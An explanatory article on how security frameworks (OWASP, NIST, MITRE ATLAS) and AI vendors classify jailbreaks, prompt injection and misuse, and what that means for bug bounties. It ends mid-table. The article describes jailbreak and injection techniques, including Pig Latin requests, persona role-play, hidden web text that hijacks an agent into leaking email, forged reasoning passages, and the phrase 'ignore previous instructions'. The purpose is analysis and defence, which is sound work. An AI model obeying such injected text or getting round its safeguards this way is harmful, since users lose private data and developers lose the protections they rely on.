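# How security frameworks and AI developers classify jailbreaks

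## What a jailbreak is and what its classification decides

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets past an artificial intelligence (AI) model's safeguards against harmful or forbidden output. Researchers and hobbyists regularly find jailbreaks, and some report them to the developer, as they would report a flaw in a web browser. The developer then has to decide what kind of problem the report describes. Security frameworks, governments and developers variously classify jailbreaks as prompt injection (a related attack on a model's instructions), misuse, a content issue outside security, or a category of their own. The classification matters because a company's rules for security flaws usually differ from its rules for complaints about what a chatbot wrote.

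### Safeguards, jailbreaks and prompt injection

The models at issue are mostly large language models, which learn from vast quantities of text to continue whatever text they receive. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues explain that this initial training leaves a model able to do things its developer doesn't want it to do. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and human ratings to curb the unwanted behaviour. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests. In *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, Parsons (2026) quotes a description of safeguards that also includes unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and auxiliary classifiers, which are separate programs that check the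 model's inputs or outputs.

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can add a safeguard through the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. For example, a bakery might use it to tell its assistant to stay polite and discuss only bread and cakes.

Jailbreaks can work because refusal training covers a narrower range of inputs than the model can understand, so the model may understand a request in an unusual form without refusing it. For example, a model that declines to write a rude limerick might write one if asked in Pig Latin. Vassilev and colleagues also describe jailbreaks that exploit conflicts between two trained habits. Models learn to follow users' instructions, so an instruction to play a foul-mouthed parrot and never leave the role can outweigh the training against foul language. Some attackers write such prompts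 by hand. Others use a program to search for strings of characters that make the answer begin with "Sure", or use one model to write jailbreaks against another.

Many jailbreaks work for a single request, but a universal jailbreak works across many different forbidden requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are most concerned with universal jailbreaks in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that anyone can look up.

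Prompt injection is input that makes a model act against the instructions of the developer or user it serves. It is possible because instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the program runs them as if its own author had written them. In direct prompt injection, the person using the model supplies the input. For example, someone tells a translation tool to ignore the translation and write a poem about ducks, and it does. In indirect prompt injection, the input is in material that the model reads. For example, a cook adds hidden white text to a recipe page telling any AI assistant to praise the cook's cat. When a visitor asks an assistant to summarize the recipe, the summary also praises the cat, and the visitor, who did nothing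 wrong, may never find out why.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, and writers distinguish them in different ways. A customer who coaxes the bakery's assistant into swearing has both overridden the system prompt and got past a safeguard. Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, keeps the terms apart. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires joining untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model. The Pig Latin limerick, sent to a model with no system prompt, is therefore a jailbreak but not a prompt injection. Microsoft instead defines a jailbreak as any technique that can make a guardrail fail, and includes both "classic" jailbreaks by the system's authorised user and indirect prompt injection by a third party.

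### The test for a security vulnerability

Security teams have an older vocabulary for software flaws, much of it used by the CVE Program, an international effort that catalogues publicly known vulnerabilities and gives each an identifier. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit with a "negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Confidentiality fails when someone reads information without authorisation, integrity when someone alters it without authorisation, and availability when authorised users cannot get a service. The definition also covers conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The organisations that assign the identifiers should not count a flaw as a vulnerability if it has no such security impact.

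The Pig Latin limerick does badly on the first part of this test. The user is logged in to their own account and types into the normal input box. The jailbreak exposes no other customer's data, changes nothing stored, and leaves the service running. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of 264 companies, reports that Google has given much the same reason for turning away jailbreak reports, saying that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". The test gives the same result if the output is instructions for a weapon instead of a limerick, although the stakes are much higher. The possible victim is then a third party who may never have used the product, and the harm happens outside the system whose confidentiality, integrity and availability the security team protects.

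Piao and colleagues support leaving such cases out by drawing a comparison with spell-checkers. A spell-checker corrects the spelling in abusive and false texts as readily as in any other, and nobody could report that as a bug. On this view, people's expectations of what software should prevent are what is new. The comparison is fair for rude limericks but weaker when a developer has built a safeguard against weapons advice and relies on it in releasing a model, because makers of spell-checkers don't commit to stopping abusive letters.

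Much of the later disagreement depends on how people read the definition's reference to security policy. A prompt that defeats a developer's ban on weapons advice exposes a vulnerability, even though no data leaks, if the ban is an explicit or implicit security policy but not if it is a rule about content. The definition alone is not enough to decide which reading is right.

Jailbreaks also don't fit security teams' usual idea of a repair. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* uses an earlier wording of the CVE definition, in which the weakness lies in a product's computational logic and the remedy typically involves changing code. A jailbroken model may have no faulty line of code to change. OpenAI has argued that such problems are unsuited to bug bounties because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Piao and colleagues call this position worrying,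 since it amounts to shipping a product while conceding that nobody can fully fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the premise that jailbreaks can't be fixed directly, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of them after seeing a few examples. A smaller difficulty is that the same input does not always produce the same output, so a team may fail to reproduce a reported jailbreak. Several vendors give this as a reason for exclusion.

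### What the label decides

A vulnerability disclosure policy is an organisation's published rules on how to report flaws to it and what testing it permits. Its scope lists the systems and kinds of flaw the organisation accepts reports about, and everything else is "out of scope". A bug bounty is a financial incentive for researchers to look for and report vulnerabilities in specific systems, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024). Many companies have only one of these, or neither. Among the 264 AI vendors that Piao and colleagues examined in 2025, 40% ran a bounty, about 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme, and 36% had no public channel.

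CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) describes how a company should handle a report once it accepts it as a vulnerability. The agency wrote the guidance with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The company should answer the researcher within a set time, such as two or three business days. Dedicated staff should handle the report, rather than customer support, who may overlook or undervalue it. They should assess its severity, and serious flaws should take priority over new features. The company should then release a fix or other mitigation within its published time frame, obtain a CVE identifier and publish an advisory that anyone can read without logging in. This is only advice, and companies fall short of it for ordinary software too, but it gives researchers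 a standard to hold companies to.

If the same company classifies a report as a content issue, these arrangements don't cover it. The report may go to a product or safety team through a feedback button or a separate mailbox. Piao and colleagues found eight vendors with a separate channel of this kind for AI problems, and none of them paid for reports sent through it.

Researchers need permission to test as well as pay. CISA and its partners recommend that disclosure policies include a safe harbour, a promise to treat good-faith research that follows the policy as authorised and not to pursue legal action over it. But testing for jailbreaks involves requesting forbidden output, which breaks the developer's usage rules, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a safe harbour may not clearly apply where the policy excludes jailbreaks. Researchers can therefore face legal risk for work that would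 produce a useful report.

The term used for a flaw affects whether a vendor's policy covers it. In the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, jailbreaking was in scope in three of its eleven mentions, prompt injection in ten of fourteen, and improper access to data in all nine. These are small numbers from 2025, and companies have revised their policies often since 2023. Even so, a researcher who could honestly describe a finding as either a jailbreak or a prompt injection had a reason to call it a prompt injection. Vendors that accepted AI flaws rarely paid less for them than for other flaws. Of 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid on the ordinary scale, nine paid more and four paid less.

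Some developers that exclude jailbreaks from their main bounty programme run separate bounties for jailbreaks in particular fields, such as biological weapons, and require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. These programmes have their own severity ratings, which set how urgently a team handles a flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade findings themselves, often by private criteria, so one company may give a low rating to a finding that another would rate highly. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts inside the companies, has no guarantee that a developer will act on its reports.

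Companies have a reason to keep scopes narrow, though. If they paid for every forbidden sentence a model produced, they would receive a flood of screenshots with no bearing on anyone's security, and staff would have to read them all. Piao and colleagues would like broader policies but accept that vendors are struggling with the volume of submissions.

### Four sample reports

Four invented reports will serve to compare the schemes.

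1. **The rude chat.** A user gets a chatbot to use abusive language in the user's own chat. Nobody else sees it.
2. **The biology jailbreak.** One prompt makes a model answer a whole set of dangerous biology questions that it should refuse. It is a universal jailbreak.
3. **The email leak.** A user asks an agent, a model that can take actions such as opening web pages and sending messages, to read a web page. Hidden text on the page makes the agent send the user's private email to a stranger.
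4. **The refund.** A customer talks a shop's assistant into a refund that the shop's rules forbid.

The email leak looks most like a traditional security flaw, with an outside attacker, an innocent user and a loss of confidentiality, and the rude chat looks least like one. The biology jailbreak works like the rude chat, since in both a user obtains text in their own session, but its worst outcome is mass death rather than an embarrassing screenshot. A scheme that sorts by breached data will therefore group those two reports together, while one that sorts by possible harm will separate them.

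The refund is also hard to classify because the customer is a legitimate user, as in most jailbreaks, but the shop itself loses money. The classification depends largely on whether the assistant only promised the refund or was able to pay it out. If it paid the refund, somebody has altered the shop's accounts against its rules. Microsoft lists a similar case, in which an attacker steers an AI system that decides on loans or job applications, among "responsible AI" risks. It lists unauthorised access to data separately, under safety and security.

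A jailbreak can be classified in four ways. It can count as prompt injection. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* notes that the security non-profit OWASP groups the two in its list of leading risks. It can count as misuse, a category NIST adds for attacks that get round restrictions on a system's use. It can also count as a content issue. According to Piao and colleagues, the browser maker Brave does not accept "AI misuse" or "issues with models" as valid vulnerabilities. Finally, it can be a category of its own, as Willison's distinction suggests.

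These labels describe different aspects of a jailbreak. "Prompt injection" describes the technique, "misuse" describes the attacker's goal, and "content issue" describes the result and, in practice, which team will handle it. An organisation can therefore apply more than one label to the same report without contradicting itself, and two organisations can agree on every fact about a jailbreak and still classify it differently.

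## OWASP: a jailbreak as a kind of prompt injection

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. It is best known for its Top 10 list of security risks in web applications. Since 2023 it has also published a Top 10 for applications built on large language models, and prompt injection has ranked first in all three editions. OWASP has always placed jailbreaks under prompt injection, but it has described them differently in each edition.

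### What the list is for

Auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's lists as a baseline, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from Respan, a company that sells testing for AI agents. OWASP's documents appear in procurement questionnaires and audit findings, and testing tools label the flaws they find with OWASP's codes, such as LLM01 for prompt injection. The lists have no legal force, and OWASP is neither a regulator nor a standards body. The 2026 edition had more than 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours, according to OWASP (2026).

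OWASP doesn't handle reports of flaws in other companies' models, so each vendor's own policy determines who gets a bounty, regardless of how OWASP classifies jailbreaks. At most, researchers can cite OWASP's classification when a vendor accepts reports of prompt injection but excludes jailbreaks.

OWASP (2023) assembled nearly 500 experts for the first edition of its list, and more than 125 of them contributed actively. They brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 threats and reduced them to ten through several rounds of voting. The list is for people who design and build applications and plug-ins that use language models. Many of them rent a model that another company trained, which limits what they can do about a jailbreak.

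### The wording in 2023, 2025 and 2026

The 2023 edition uses "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection, which happens when a malicious user "overwrites or reveals the underlying system prompt". By this definition, a customer who gets a bakery's assistant to print its system prompt has jailbroken it, even if the prompt contains nothing sensitive. But someone who gets a model with no system prompt to produce content it was trained to refuse has not, because there was no system prompt to overwrite or reveal. OWASP probably didn't intend to exclude such cases, since the entry's reading list includes a paper on universal attacks against models' safety training.

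OWASP (2024) closed the gap in its 2025 edition, published in November 2024. That edition defines jailbreaking as "a form of prompt injection" in which the attacker's input makes the model "disregard its safety protocols entirely". The definition now covers the model's safety rules regardless of their source, so it includes the limerick. Read strictly, however, "entirely" would exclude most jailbreaks, including one that makes the model answer biology questions it would normally refuse but leaves its other refusals in place.

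The same edition widened the definition of prompt injection to include cases with no attacker. In one of OWASP's examples, a company hides an instruction in a job advertisement to detect applications written by AI. An applicant who doesn't know about the instruction asks a model to improve a CV for the job, and the model follows the hidden instruction. OWASP classifies this as an unintentional injection.

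OWASP published the current edition on August 3, 2026. According to Respan, it defines prompt injection as input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. Direct injection comes from the user or from someone with the user's access, and jailbreaking is direct injection in which the attacker aims to make the model violate its safety protocols.

If a jailbreak is defined by its goal, a user who gets past a safeguard by accident hasn't jailbroken the model, even though the output may be identical to an attacker's. The definition is also hard to apply, because a company can usually see from its logs what a prompt did but has to guess why someone wrote it. And because OWASP now treats jailbreaks as a subset of direct injection, hidden text on a web page that makes an assistant abuse its user is not a jailbreak, though it would be under Microsoft's definition.

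The definition's reference to the application's developer also makes some cases hard to classify. For example, a developer who wants an assistant that swears might write a system prompt that gets a rented model past its refusals. The model then behaves as the developer intended, so by this definition there is no prompt injection and therefore no jailbreak, though the company that trained the model would probably disagree.

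### One stream of text

OWASP treats prompt injection as a single risk because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel and, in the words of the 2023 edition, "do not segregate instructions and external data from each other". Labels may mark who wrote each part of the text, but nothing guarantees that the model will treat those parts differently.

Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, and programmers found a dependable fix. In a parameterized query, the program sends the database a command with blanks in it and supplies the user's text separately. The database puts the text in the blanks and never runs it as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, a software security firm, that every available defence therefore makes an attack less likely to succeed but can't rule it out. Steve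 Wilson, who founded the language model list, said in the same article that in 2023 prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful developers could largely avoid, but he no longer thinks so.

The argument for listing jailbreaks with prompt injection is that both exploit a model's inability to keep track of whose instructions it should follow. An email assistant obeys hidden text because it can't reliably tell an outsider's words from its user's. A chatbot that agrees to play a foul-mouthed parrot has likewise followed a user's words over rules that should take priority.

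### Different repairs

The 2025 edition also gives different remedies for the two attacks. Application developers can reduce prompt injection through system prompts and input handling. But "effective prevention of jailbreaking requires ongoing updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms", which the company that trained the model usually has to make.

Most of the measures that OWASP recommends for prompt injection limit the damage from a successful attack. OWASP advises developers to give the model only the access it needs, require a person to approve risky actions, and mark outside text as untrusted. A bakery can, for example, block its AI assistant from reading customers' payment details, so that an attacker who takes control of the assistant can't get them. These measures wouldn't stop the assistant from writing something dangerous, because a model needs no special access to write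 text.

The division is not complete, because OWASP also recommends input and output filters, which an application developer can install and which may catch jailbreaks as well as injections. Its examples of prompt injection include familiar jailbreaking techniques, such as malicious instructions in several languages or in code, and a string of apparently meaningless characters that gets past safety measures. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* links in its reference list to separate entries for injection and jailbreaks in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

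A security team can therefore learn something from the label about how an attack works, but much less about who should fix it. When a company finds a jailbreak in its product and files it under LLM01, the company's supplier may be the only one able to fix it.

### Willison's objection

Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. He reserves it for attacks on applications that combine untrusted text with a developer's trusted prompt, so he objects to counting every jailbreak as an injection. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* also treats the two as different techniques, but notes that people often use the words as synonyms.

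Willison's concern is partly practical. He argues that a jailbreak usually results in an embarrassing screenshot, whereas a prompt injection can expose the private data of an application's users. A developer who thinks the two are the same may assume that both only make chatbots say offensive things, leave the problem to the model's maker, and ship an assistant that anyone can hijack with an email. His comparison of harms is less convincing for jailbreaks that elicit dangerous biological information, but developers still need to know which attacks they can do something about.

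Almost every model in use receives trusted and untrusted text joined together. Even without a system prompt, chat software adds labels showing where the user's message begins and ends. Models that reason before answering also add their private reasoning to the same text. A jailbreak can exploit this mixing just as a prompt injection does.

Willison's online collection of notes, *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, describes research that supports this reply. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models rely heavily on writing style to distinguish their own privileged text from a user's, and can give style more weight than the labels on the text. In one attack, a user makes a forbidden request, mentions wearing a green shirt, and adds a passage in the style of the model's private reasoning, which states that policy allows such help for people wearing green. Some models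 treat the passage as their own reasoning and comply. When the researchers reworded such passages to remove the style but keep the meaning, the average success rate of the attacks in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%. They call the cause "role confusion" and regard it as a central difficulty in defending against prompt injection.

Their green-shirt attack is a jailbreak, so at least some jailbreaks share a mechanism with injection, but the argument doesn't extend to all of them. Hidden text on web pages and forged reasoning would not work on a model that could always identify who had written each word it read. The Pig Latin limerick might still work on that model, because the user really did ask for it. That attack succeeded because training failed to make the model decline the request. OWASP's grouping therefore fits jailbreaks that borrow someone else's authority, while Willison's distinction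 fits those that disguise what the user wants.

### How OWASP ranked the risks in 2026

OWASP ranked the entries in its first two editions by practitioners' votes alone. For the 2026 edition, its project leads also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. They built classifiers to sort the records by type of risk, and 6,639 had enough detail to be sorted. The vote counted for three quarters of each entry's weight and the incidents for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the leads reasoned that a single noisy year of data shouldn't overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, but that a wide gap between the vote and the data should be able to move an entry up or down a tier.

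Prompt injection had one of the widest gaps between the practitioner vote and the incident record. Practitioners voted it first, but on incident counts alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. The project leads attribute this to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes their explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Misinformation showed the opposite pattern. It ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, and finished seventh.

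The defence effect is plausible, but a low count has other possible explanations. Attackers may use prompt injection less often than practitioners fear. Databases may also record what an attack did instead of how it began, so that an injection that leaked email is listed as a disclosure of sensitive information. The count alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from a company that sells application security tools, is too confident in treating the low count as a sign that defences are working. Wilson himself says that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If he and the project leads are both right, the defences that keep incidents down must be mostly outside the models, in permissions and approval steps.

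The count is close to useless for jailbreaks because the ranking has a single entry for prompt injection, and that entry's position doesn't show how many of its incidents were jailbreaks. Most of the sources are also a poor place to look for jailbreaks. Vulnerability databases mainly hold flaws that someone has accepted as vulnerabilities, and many vendors don't accept jailbreaks as such. A successful jailbreak may also leave no public trace, since only the user who wanted the output sees it.

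The defence effect also cannot explain a shortage of jailbreaks in the records, because the universal jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe are evidently not scarce.

### The four sample reports

Applying OWASP's definitions to the four sample reports gives the following results.

| Report | Entries in the 2026 list | Jailbreak in the 2023 wording? | Jailbreak in the 2026 wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
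| Rude chat | Prompt Injection | Only if it overrides a system prompt | Yes, if the user meant to defeat the safeguard |
| Biology jailbreak | Prompt Injection | Only if it overrides a system prompt | Yes |
| Email leak | Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure, Excessive Agency | No | No |
| Refund | Prompt Injection, and Excessive Agency if the assistant can pay | Yes | Probably not |

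OWASP puts the rude chat and the biology jailbreak under the same entry, though their possible consequences differ enormously. In the 2025 edition, OWASP explains that the severity of an injection depends largely on the business setting and on how much the model can do. By the second measure, a biology jailbreak in an ordinary chat window could look minor, because the model can only write text.

OWASP's main advice in 2026 also suits the biology jailbreak badly. Invicti quotes OWASP as saying, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." OWASP instead advises developers to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. This is sensible for an assistant with access to a database, because a developer can cut its permissions. In the biology jailbreak, the danger is in the answers, which do their harm after leaving the system. Output filters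 could still help, but otherwise much depends on the model refusing.

The email leak fits the list much better. The hidden text is an indirect prompt injection, and the loss of the user's private email is a disclosure of sensitive information. A third entry, Excessive Agency, covers weaknesses that let a model do damage when its output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause. OWASP traces these weaknesses to tools that do too much, permissions that are too broad, or too little human approval. Respan gives the example of an extension that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send from it. In the sample report, the user asked the agent to read a web page, which doesn't require sending email. If the agent had needed the user's approval to send anything, the email might have stayed private even if the injection succeeded.

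Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third in 2026, and both the vote and the incident data supported the move. OWASP also has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. The language model list covers a model that serves as one component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that uses tools, keeps memories and has effects elsewhere. The email agent is near the boundary between the two, and OWASP advises developers of such systems to read both lists.

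The refund is a direct injection, because the customer made the assistant act against the shop's intentions. Under the 2023 wording it is also a jailbreak, because the customer overrode the system prompt. Under the 2026 wording it probably isn't, because the customer wanted money and a refund rule isn't really a safety protocol. Excessive Agency applies if the assistant could pay the refund without a person checking. If it could only promise one, the attack is still a prompt injection, but a member of staff can refuse to pay.

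## NIST and MITRE ATLAS: jailbreaks as misuse and as a separate technique

OWASP classifies jailbreaks under prompt injection. NIST, the US standards institute, classifies each attack by both its method and the attacker's goal, and associates jailbreaks with the goal of misuse. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, lists jailbreaking and prompt injection as separate techniques in its ATLAS catalogue.

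### How NIST classifies attacks

NIST published the current edition of its taxonomy, AI 100-2 E2025, in March 2025. Vassilev and colleagues based it on the research literature and conversations with specialists, and they hope it will give machine learning researchers and security staff a common vocabulary. The guidance is voluntary.

The taxonomy has five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The Pig Latin limerick targets a generative system, which produces content, whereas a predictive system such as a spam filter sorts what it receives. The attack happens after deployment, not during training. The attacker's goal is to get an answer that the model should refuse to give. The only capability the attacker needs is "query access", the ability to send the model messages, and the attacker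 needs no knowledge of how the model works inside.

Three of the goals apply to both types of system, and they closely match the availability, integrity and confidentiality that security teams already protect. An attacker who corrupts a spam filter's training data until the filter is useless attacks its availability. A spammer who rewords a message until it gets through violates the filter's integrity, and someone who works out whose emails trained the filter compromises privacy. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" where security teams would usually say "confidentiality", because researchers in the field customarily do.

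### Misuse as a fourth goal

Section 3.1.2 adds a fourth attacker goal for generative systems, "misuse enablement" (NISTAML.04). The attacker seeks to "deliberately circumvent technical restrictions imposed by the GenAI system's owner on its ...". Vassilev and colleagues give the example of restrictions on outputs that could harm other people.

In an integrity violation, the attacker forces a system "to misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce what the attacker wants. A jailbreak appears to fit that description, since the developer intended the model to refuse, so it isn't obvious that generative systems need a fourth attacker goal. Vassilev and colleagues don't discuss the overlap, but they say that integrity violations let attackers exploit the trust that users place in a system. A jailbreak usually doesn't exploit that trust, because the user is the attacker and gets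 the output they wanted.

Section 3.3 defines a direct prompting attack (NISTAML.018) as one that arises "when the attacker is the primary user of the system" and works through messages to the model. Direct prompt injection is a narrower term for attacks in which the user's instructions are added to more trusted ones, such as the system prompt. A jailbreak is "a direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", for example by getting past refusals to enable misuse. The glossary has the same definition.

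By these definitions, a jailbreak such as the Pig Latin limerick doesn't have to be a prompt injection, so NIST's view is closer to Willison's than to OWASP's.

However, Vassilev and colleagues don't apply the distinction consistently. They label NISTAML.018 "Prompt Injection" in their index, and in their section on defences they use "direct prompt injection" for attacks that include ordinary jailbreaks. They also list jailbreaking as a technique for indirect prompt injection, although their definition of a jailbreak requires the attacker to be the user.

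### One prompt, several goals

NIST classifies methods and goals separately, so the same method can appear under several goals. Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI assistant to play a parrot that never refuses anything. If the assistant then swears, the customer has got past a restriction on output, and the goal was misuse. If the customer asks for the confidential system prompt and gets it, the goal was to invade privacy. If the assistant can use the shop's database and runs a command that the customer wrote, the customer has violated the system's integrity.

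The first case is the clearest jailbreak, although a refusal to reveal the system prompt also restricts output. The index lists NISTAML.018 under all four goals, including availability.

The attacker's goal and position also affect which defences are useful. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that companies monitor use and ban people who appear to have malicious intent. This makes sense for misuse, where the user is the attacker, but would be pointless and unfair after an indirect injection in which the user was the victim.

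For misuse, they also suggest making a successful attack less useful to the attacker. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, or try to make the model unlearn it afterwards, so that a jailbroken model has less to reveal. Both measures suit the biology jailbreak better than restricting the model's permissions does. But filtering the data may make a model worse at recognising harmful content, and attackers have extracted information that a model had supposedly unlearned.

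Training is unlikely to eliminate jailbreaks. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it, so training that only makes the behaviour rarer leaves the model open to attack. They still recommend testing, because it can make attacks too difficult for many attackers.

### From abuse to misuse

NIST's previous edition, dated 2023 but published in January 2024, called the fourth goal "abuse". Vassilev and colleagues wrote that abuse occurs when an attacker "repurposes a GenAI system's intended use to achieve their own objectives". Their examples were promoting hate speech, generating media that incites violence, and producing material for cyberattacks.

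That definition doesn't require the attacker to defeat a safeguard. Someone who used an unguarded model to write scam emails could have committed abuse under the 2023 edition, but would not have carried out a misuse attack under the 2025 edition, because there was no restriction to get around.

The 2025 edition also does not specify which uses are harmful. Vassilev and colleagues explain that attackers use much the same techniques whatever a restriction forbids, so a taxonomy can classify the techniques without naming the forbidden uses. This makes the category more useful to companies with different rules, but it also puts obscene limericks and weapons instructions in the same category.

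The 2023 edition defined a jailbreak as "a direct prompt injection for the purpose of model abuse", so it treated every jailbreak as a prompt injection, as OWASP does. The 2025 edition put jailbreaks under a new, broader term, "direct prompting attack". It also dropped a separate section on abuse through indirect prompt injection and added integrity to the goals of direct attacks, with the example of a user manipulating an agent's tools.

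The 2025 edition's authors include Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute and Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute. The 2023 edition had four authors, none from either government institute. Cisco, which employs two of the 2025 authors, describes the update as a transatlantic partnership to align approaches across regions. The institutes' involvement may explain the closer attention to safeguards, but the 2025 edition states only that all its authors contributed equally.

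NIST doesn't appear to have published a revision or new draft of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues since the March 2025 edition, which its web page still listed as final in November 2026. A June 2025 note reports an error on the first page of the attack index, which NIST plans to correct in a future update.

### Is misuse a security problem?

NIST's taxonomy includes misuse among attackers' goals, but its definition covers only cases where the attacker circumvents a technical restriction. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this means a defence applied to the system, such as a system prompt or safety training. A rule that exists only in the terms of service doesn't qualify. If the terms forbid homework essays but the model writes one when a pupil asks, the pupil has broken the rules without attacking the system.

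The main text also requires the attacker to act "deliberately", which excludes a user who gets past a safeguard by accident. The glossary omits that word, so its definition arguably includes such a user.

These conditions exclude rules that nobody has tried to enforce technically, but they still cover many trivial cases. For example, a bakery's system prompt is a technical restriction, so a customer who tricks the bakery's assistant into discussing football has circumvented one. Vassilev and colleagues mention harm to others as an example of what a restriction might prevent, but they don't make it a condition.

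Inclusion in the taxonomy also doesn't make an attack a security incident. Vassilev and colleagues don't rate the severity of attacks or recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, which they say depends on the application. They describe availability, integrity and privacy as the three main types of security violation, and add misuse as another attacker objective. They also say resistance to attacks may matter "in areas beyond the remit of security, such as in AI safety".

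The taxonomy therefore can't settle a dispute between a researcher and a company over whether a jailbreak is a security vulnerability. It helps a little with the security policy part of the CVE Program's definition, because a technical restriction is good evidence that a developer meant to enforce a rule. But NIST leaves open whether such a rule is a *security* policy.

### MITRE ATLAS: a jailbreak as one step in an attack

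MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) catalogues the steps attackers take against AI systems, in the same format as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as gaining access or stealing data, and a technique is a way to achieve it. Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics, in a sequence that begins with reconnaissance.

Security teams can use the catalogue to describe an attack step by step and to rehearse their response. MITRE (2026) says it is developing instructions and code for these rehearsals. The first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and the code lets a team choose which model to test.

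MITRE ATLAS has had separate entries for LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) and LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) since October 2023. In the current wording, from May 2026, a jailbreak induces a model to "ignore, circumvent, or override its safety/alignment behaviors and/or guardrails" so that it produces "outputs the model is intended to withhold". In a prompt injection, an attacker writes prompts that make a model "act in unintended ways", often by ignoring its original instructions. Injections can be direct, indirect or "triggered" by an action by the user or an event in the victim's system.

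MITRE also counts some attacks that involve no prompt as jailbreaks. Someone with a copy of an open model can retrain it to stop refusing, or remove its safeguards, and then share the "uncensored" version. NIST calls this retraining "fine-tuning circumvention", which requires control of the model. The distinction between prompting a model and altering it matters to anyone handling reports, because a developer can't recall altered copies.

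ATLAS also lists prompt injection under a different tactic, Execution, the stage at which an attacker gets their own instructions to run. It lists jailbreaking under Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation. An attacker might jailbreak a company's assistant to get past its guardrails and obtain confidential information, or to make it use tools that the attacker can't reach directly.

Defense Evasion doesn't describe jailbreaks well. MITRE defines the tactic as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, but someone who persuades a chatbot to write an offensive poem may not be trying to avoid detection. In its entry on jailbreaks, MITRE seems to use the term more loosely, to include overcoming the model's own guidelines.

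Because ATLAS is a catalogue of attack techniques, MITRE treats a jailbreak as a means to something else. Intruders usually escalate their privileges so that they can do something further, and the next entries in the catalogue describe what they do. MITRE gives examples of what can follow a jailbreak, including leaked data, malicious commands, targeted phishing messages and control of an agent. Defenders can then look for ways to stop the later steps even if they can't prevent the jailbreak.

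In ATLAS too, jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap in practice. MITRE says people may use direct prompt injection to generate harmful content, and it lists "ignore previous instructions", the best-known form of prompt injection, as a jailbreaking strategy. Analysts can record both techniques for the same prompt, using the injection entry to describe how the attacker's instructions reached the model and the jailbreak entry to describe the safeguard they overcame.

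The catalogue has less information on defending against either technique. MITRE also runs D3FEND, a companion catalogue that matches attacks with defensive measures through the "artifacts" they affect, such as files or network traffic. D3FEND's entries for the two techniques, *LLM Jailbreak* and *LLM Prompt Injection*, do not yet have any artifacts defined.

### The four sample reports

Applying both schemes to the four sample reports gives the following results.

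| Report | Method in NIST's taxonomy | Goal in NIST's taxonomy | Techniques in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude chat | Direct prompting attack, jailbreak | Misuse | LLM Jailbreak |
| Biology jailbreak | Direct prompting attack, jailbreak | Misuse | LLM Jailbreak, then External Harms if someone uses the answers to hurt people |
| Email leak | Indirect prompt injection | Privacy | LLM Prompt Injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation, LLM Data Leakage |
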